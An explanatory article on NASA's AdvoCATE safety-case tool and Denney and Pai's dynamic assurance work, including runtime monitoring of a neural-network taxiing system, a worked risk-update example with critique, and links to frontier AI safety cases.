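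AdvoCATE can get stronger support for some claims by running a verification tool. In the Swift example, an engineer starts with an ordinary claim that the autopilot correctly controls the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll. The engineer enters a formal version of the claim, which AdvoCATE passes to AutoCert. Each verification condition becomes a smaller claim in the argument, with a proof from the theorem prover Spass as evidence.

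AdvoCATE also adds two claims that AutoCert can't prove: that the formal statement means the same as the original requirement, and that the variable in the program represents the aileron. An engineer has to support these in some other way, and a mistake in either could make a valid proof irrelevant.

In 2018, developers still had to write special code to connect each verification tool. Denney returned to the subject with Irfan Sljivo and Jonathan Menzies in a 2023 conference paper, *Guided Integration of Formal Verification in Assurance Cases*. Brat's slides from the end of a NASA project, *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, list Sljivo, Denney and Pai as researchers on AdvoCATE. Their latest work described there extends safety cases to systems in operation.

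### Who has used it

The best-documented uses are NASA's own flights. The FAA accepted the MIZOPEX case, which Denney and Pai describe as the first known safety case accepted for civilian unmanned flights in American airspace. However, the case was mainly a written report. The FAA didn't require an explicit argument, and Denney and Pai were still preparing one after the approval. The approval is therefore good evidence for their safety analysis, but it only weakly supports the value of GSN.

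The FAA also approved the case for Crows Landing. According to Denney and Pai, this was the first approved civil safety case for using ground-based detection to fly beyond the operator's sight in American airspace. Denney also lists a case for Reno-Stead Airport in Nevada, which the team later transferred to Reno.

It is less clear how much other organisations have used AdvoCATE. In a 2020 article, NASA reported that the team had briefed the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that companies working on aircraft, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had requested the tool. These requests don't show that the companies used it. The article says that use within NASA was growing, but it doesn't name the companies or describe a case that they built. Brat later listed Boeing, the FAA and the defence research agency DARPA in a table about the tool's impact, but didn't say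 what they did with it. SCSC's *Tools* still listed AdvoCATE among GSN software in May 2025.

### Confirmation bias and the evaluator's view

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known objection to safety cases, which is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and miss signs of danger. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a serious example. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, who found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise.

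Leveson preferred required procedures. She argued in an email discussion (*NYTimes*, 2014) that following a specific process avoids confirmation bias, because developers don't choose what information to give the regulator. This seems too strong, since engineers following a fixed process still have to decide what counts as a hazard and how hard to look for one.

But the basic worry is reasonable, and some supporters of safety cases accept it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the risk of confirmation bias credible, although they reject some other criticisms. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

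A structured argument can help by giving people specific claims to challenge. For example, one objection to the claim that ground radar can detect other aircraft is that a radar can't see into the "cone of silence" directly above it. The 2017 argument by Denney and Pai includes a separate branch about detection in this area. They also recommend that engineers look for evidence against the case and reasons to doubt each step, then revise the argument.

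Somebody still has to think of the counterargument. Another part of the 2017 argument depends on the assumption that the list of hazards is complete and correct. AdvoCATE can show a reviewer that the case relies on this assumption, but it can't find a missing hazard. An outside reviewer whose job is to find faults would probably do more to counter the bias than any feature of the notation.

Habli, who had worked with Denney and Pai since 2011, joined Alexander and Hawkins in suggesting that automation might even make the problem worse. Safety cases may work partly because writing them makes engineers think harder about their system, and a tool that fills in the argument could remove some of that benefit. Denney and Pai expected automation to save time and reduce errors, but they called this a hypothesis and based it partly on their own experience.

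There is little evidence to settle the wider dispute either. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort.

Denney acknowledged a related weakness in the 2020 interview with NASA. The people who evaluate safety cases are among the most important users of a tool like AdvoCATE, but he said of the team, "we don't have personal experience with that". The team had designed its queries and summaries partly for regulators without having worked as regulators. Denney planned to rely on former colleagues at Ames for advice, and said the team needed to hear from the people who make the decisions.

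## Keeping a safety case true in operation, including for machine learning

Critics often complain that people write a safety case to get a system approved and then forget about it. Timothy Kelly, whose doctoral thesis is a standard source on GSN, criticised this "safety case shelf-ware" in a 2008 article cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

In the 2020 interview with NASA, Denney called this criticism unfair. Denney agreed that a safety case is traditionally "a static thing", but said it should be "an active document you use to govern your activities", which people update as they learn more about the hazards and how well their precautions work. Denney was defending the method more than the usual practice. AdvoCATE didn't yet fully support this kind of updating either. Denney said the team still wanted a way to bring operational information into it.

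The safety argument for the Arctic flights, for example, assumed that the radar reliably detected other aircraft. If the radar got worse in a second season, the argument's diagram would look the same. Somebody would have to measure the radar's performance and connect the result to the claim.

### From confidence to monitoring

Denney had worked on measurement since 2011. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli noted that most safety arguments contain few numbers, partly because engineers rarely have enough data to measure very high reliability in software, and partly because evidence such as expert judgement is subjective. But they thought numbers were a much better way to assess confidence where people collect data systematically.

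Their method built a probability model from the structure of the argument. Using it is difficult because someone has to put a number on judgments such as how far to trust an expert's review. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reviewed such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice, and found that proponents usually offered a plausible example instead of a controlled test. By 2020 Denney and Pai had accepted part of this criticism, writing that the earlier methods relied on subjective data and were hard to validate objectively.

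In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. They wanted to connect a system's monitoring to changes in its safety argument, so that engineers could act before an accident. For the Arctic radar, this could mean counting missed aircraft and reviewing the detection claim if the count got too high. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, credit the three with coining the term, but complain that the early research didn't explain how to define the monitors or what to do when one raises an alarm.

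### A neural network that helps steer an aircraft

Machine learning makes monitoring more important. AutoCert could check the Swift's autopilot code against a formula, but no such formula exists for recognising a runway in a photograph. A neural network learns to recognise runways from examples, and it may fail when a runway looks different from them.

Denney and Pai studied this with Erfan Asaadi, using an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. An industrial partner supplied the system, and DARPA funded the research. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a neural network of about 100 layers estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. An ordinary controller then steers the aircraft.

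Their first paper, presented in 2019, was about the network alone. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) trained a second model to predict the network's error on each image and the uncertainty in that prediction. In familiar conditions, 91% of the actual errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, close to the expected 95%. The uncertainty rose for images with fog or evening light, which neither model had been trained on. Such a rise could be used to alert the aircraft's systems that the network may be unreliable. However, the uncertainty was also high for about the first 350 images of one run in clear weather at noon, possibly because the second model had been trained on too few such images.

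Even if the network is accurate, the aircraft can leave the centreline, for example because the controller steers badly. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore measured a property of the whole aircraft, the probability that its true position is within 2 metres of the centreline.

They calculated this with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities affect each other over time. It divides the width of the runway into nine strips and gives each one a probability, using:

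- the aircraft's probable position a moment ago
- the estimates that the controller was using to steer
- the current image, which 280 decision trees convert into a probability for each strip
- a check for unusual images, which make the image a less reliable guide to position.

The assurance measure is the sum of the values for the seven strips within 2 metres of the centreline. The model can also forecast the aircraft's position about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long it would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

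The team built the model using about 37,000 images from a commercial flight simulator. In one test scenario, the probability of being within 2 metres was about 95%. The team counted the claim as false if the probability of being outside reached 30%. They chose this threshold with their partner's engineers to prevent overruns without stopping the aircraft too often.

They then compared the model with the network's position estimates in conditions that were new to both. In the table, a violation means the aircraft was actually 2 metres or more from the centreline.

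| Network's training | Test conditions | Violations detected (network → model) | Safe positions accepted (network → model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 95% → 100% | 85% → 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 87% → 100% | 83% → 100% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% → 100% | 87% → 100% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% → 99% | 100% → 80% |
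| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Clear, 11:45 | 20% → 80% | 100% → 98% |

The results were most striking in overcast weather at 12:15. The network's estimates missed almost every violation, while the model detected almost all of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. The team was "cautiously optimistic", which seems about right, since all the tests took place in a simulator and the team left checking the model's software for later. The model had also learned from data, so it needs its own assurance.

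### Updates during and between missions

Asaadi, Denney and colleagues presented the wider idea in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (*IEEE Computer*, 2020). A dynamic assurance case combines the written argument and the safety architecture with measurements like the one for taxiing.

In their 2023 talk *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai distinguished updates during a mission from updates between missions. During a mission, software has to react within seconds, for example by stopping the aircraft. Between missions, people can use the collected data to revise the case. They thought the written argument should rarely change, because if operational experience forces a change, the argument was invalid from the start.

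They gave rules for what to do with the results, including:

- If barriers do worse than expected but the overall risk still meets the target, improve the barriers or accept the risk.
- If the risk exceeds the target, the design is probably unsafe, so stop operating and reassess it.
- If every cause and barrier performs as expected but the overall risk still rises, the design is incomplete.

The last rule is useful because it can reveal a hazard that nobody put in the diagram.

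### The taxiing example

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, worked out how to revise the risk between missions. They define dynamic assurance as continued, justified confidence that a system in operation stays at its approved level of risk. Their example, which uses illustrative figures, is again an aircraft that taxis using a neural network, this time at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility.

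The accident to avoid is an overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. One possible cause is dirt or water hiding the centreline, which makes the network misjudge the aircraft's position. A barrier called perception failover should then disengage the network. If the aircraft still strays too far, emergency braking should stop it.

In 32 flight tests before approval, perception failover works 24 times and fails 8 times. Denney and Pai represent its integrity by the distribution Beta(24, 8), which describes how plausible each possible value is given these results. The mean is 24/32, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is about 0.075.

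A safety indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and a stated amount of exposure. Here, the barrier may fail at most 2 times in 10 taxi operations.

**A change in operation.** To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator lets the network stay in control for longer after the position starts to deviate. Measured against the original requirement, the barrier now fails 4 times in 10 operations, which breaks the limit. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

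`Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12)`

The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714.

The cause is an obscured centreline, which had an estimated probability of 5%, from Beta(10, 190). Because the barrier can fail only when something triggers it, Denney and Pai infer that the line was obscured in 4 of the 10 operations. This raises the estimate to 6.7%, the mean of Beta(14, 196).

With both new values in the bow tie calculation, the probability of an overrun rises from 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.39 × 10⁻⁵, or from about 1 in 62,500 operations to 1 in 42,000. The risk ratio, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. But the risk category is still "low", so the change might look acceptable.

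In a second change, the operator allows the aircraft to stray further before it brakes. The integrity of emergency braking is now about 0.96, and the probability of an overrun rises to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,200), which is about 15 times the approved level and above the safety target.

This is an example of practical drift, a gradual rise in operational risk that people neither intend nor notice as they relax safety margins to improve performance. Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic when everyone is speeding.

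Practical drift is hard to notice because accidents remain rare. Even with a 1 in 4,200 chance of an overrun per operation, an operator has about a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations without one, and could easily conclude that the changes were safe. Counting barrier failures gives a much earlier warning. Denney and Pai also suggest tracking the risk ratio over time, since it can rise steadily while the risk category stays the same.

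### Problems with the example

The general point is convincing, but some of the numbers are inconsistent. To choose the indicator's threshold, Denney and Pai took an integrity value of at least 0.8254, which is one standard deviation above the mean, as confirmation that the barrier works well enough. They then allow 2 failures in 10, but that success rate of 0.8 is just below 0.8254. If they applied their criterion strictly, they could allow only one failure in 10.

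Ten operations is also a very small sample. If a barrier's true integrity is exactly 0.75, the approved estimate, it will fail at least 3 times in 10 uses about 47% of the time. An alarm from this indicator would justify a closer look, but it would be only weak evidence that the barrier had got worse.

A more serious problem is that they count successes inconsistently. When they update the barrier, they count the 6 operations without a failure as successes. When they update the cause, they treat the centreline as visible in those same 6 operations, which means that nothing tested the barrier. The published risk ratio of 1.49 is too low whichever assumption is used throughout. If the line was obscured in only 4 operations, the barrier failed every time it was tested, its integrity falls to 24/36, or 0.667, and the ratio is about 1.7. If the line was obscured in all 10 operations and the barrier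 worked in 6, the ratio is about 2.1.

This mistake could matter a lot with more data. The same method would raise the barrier's estimated integrity from 0.75 to 0.99 after 1,000 operations with a clearly visible centreline, even though the aircraft had never needed the barrier.

The calculation also combines 32 tests of the original barrier with 10 operations of the relaxed one. The relaxed barrier worked in at most 60% of those operations, but including the older tests raises the estimate to 71%, so the method is slow to detect the kind of change it is meant to find.

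Denney and Pai illustrate how to set indicators with a target of one overrun in a million operations, which they convert to one in 100,000 for conditions that apply to 10% of operations. The approved risk in the example, 1.6 in 100,000, exceeds the converted target, although they assume that it meets the approved target.

They acknowledge several other limits. The updates use a binomial model, which treats each operation as an independent trial with the same chance of success. This model may be suitable only at first. Their prototype uses only the means, so it doesn't show how uncertain the final risk is. And people may reasonably doubt any calculated probability for very rare events. Denney and Pai see the risk ratio as a partial answer, because it measures change instead of absolute risk. The ratio helps if the same error affects both probabilities, but it can't correct a wrong count of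 failures.

### Reception and use for frontier AI

Denney, Menzies and Pai showed an early version of live updates in AdvoCATE in May 2023. In May 2024, Denney and Pai described a prototype that imports data in real time, calculates the indicators, and marks each one green or red. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues wrote in March 2024, in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, that AdvoCATE could not maintain assurance cases. They cited the 2018 paper on the tool, so their description was out of date. The claim was too strong even for 2018, when AdvoCATE could already regenerate an argument from a changed hazard table.

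But Sorokin and colleagues had more automated maintenance in mind. Their software, which they tried on a self-parking car, finds the claims that a changed requirement affects and reruns the tools that supply the evidence. Denney and Pai's prototype shows engineers that an indicator has crossed its limit, but the two mostly left what to change in the system and its safety case to future work.

Ratiu and colleagues also raise a general doubt about indicators, since a claim can be false while its indicator still looks fine. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by checking whether an accident ever happens without an earlier warning. Practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce", according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work alongside people.

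The idea has since appeared in work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues cite the 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli when they object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards. They believe AI developers should build a safety case throughout a model's life, starting before training. However, Habli co-wrote both papers, so the citation is weak evidence that the idea has spread widely.

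*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues for dynamic assurance, partly because a supplier can update a model without the agreement of the people who built a system on it, which may invalidate the old evidence. The paper draws on a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues to connect the claims in a frontier AI safety case to live measurements and safety performance indicators. This is close to Denney and Pai's approach, but such indicators were already well established in aviation, so the similarity doesn't prove that one came from the other.

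The taxiing calculation would be hard to apply directly to a general-purpose model. Engineers can list the main ways an aircraft might leave a runway and count how often each barrier fails. But Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so a list of threats could be incomplete from the start.

Denney's publications on AI are about assuring particular systems, such as aircraft that use cameras to taxi or land. In them, a neural network is one component of a machine, and the question is whether the machine's risk stays acceptable under stated conditions.
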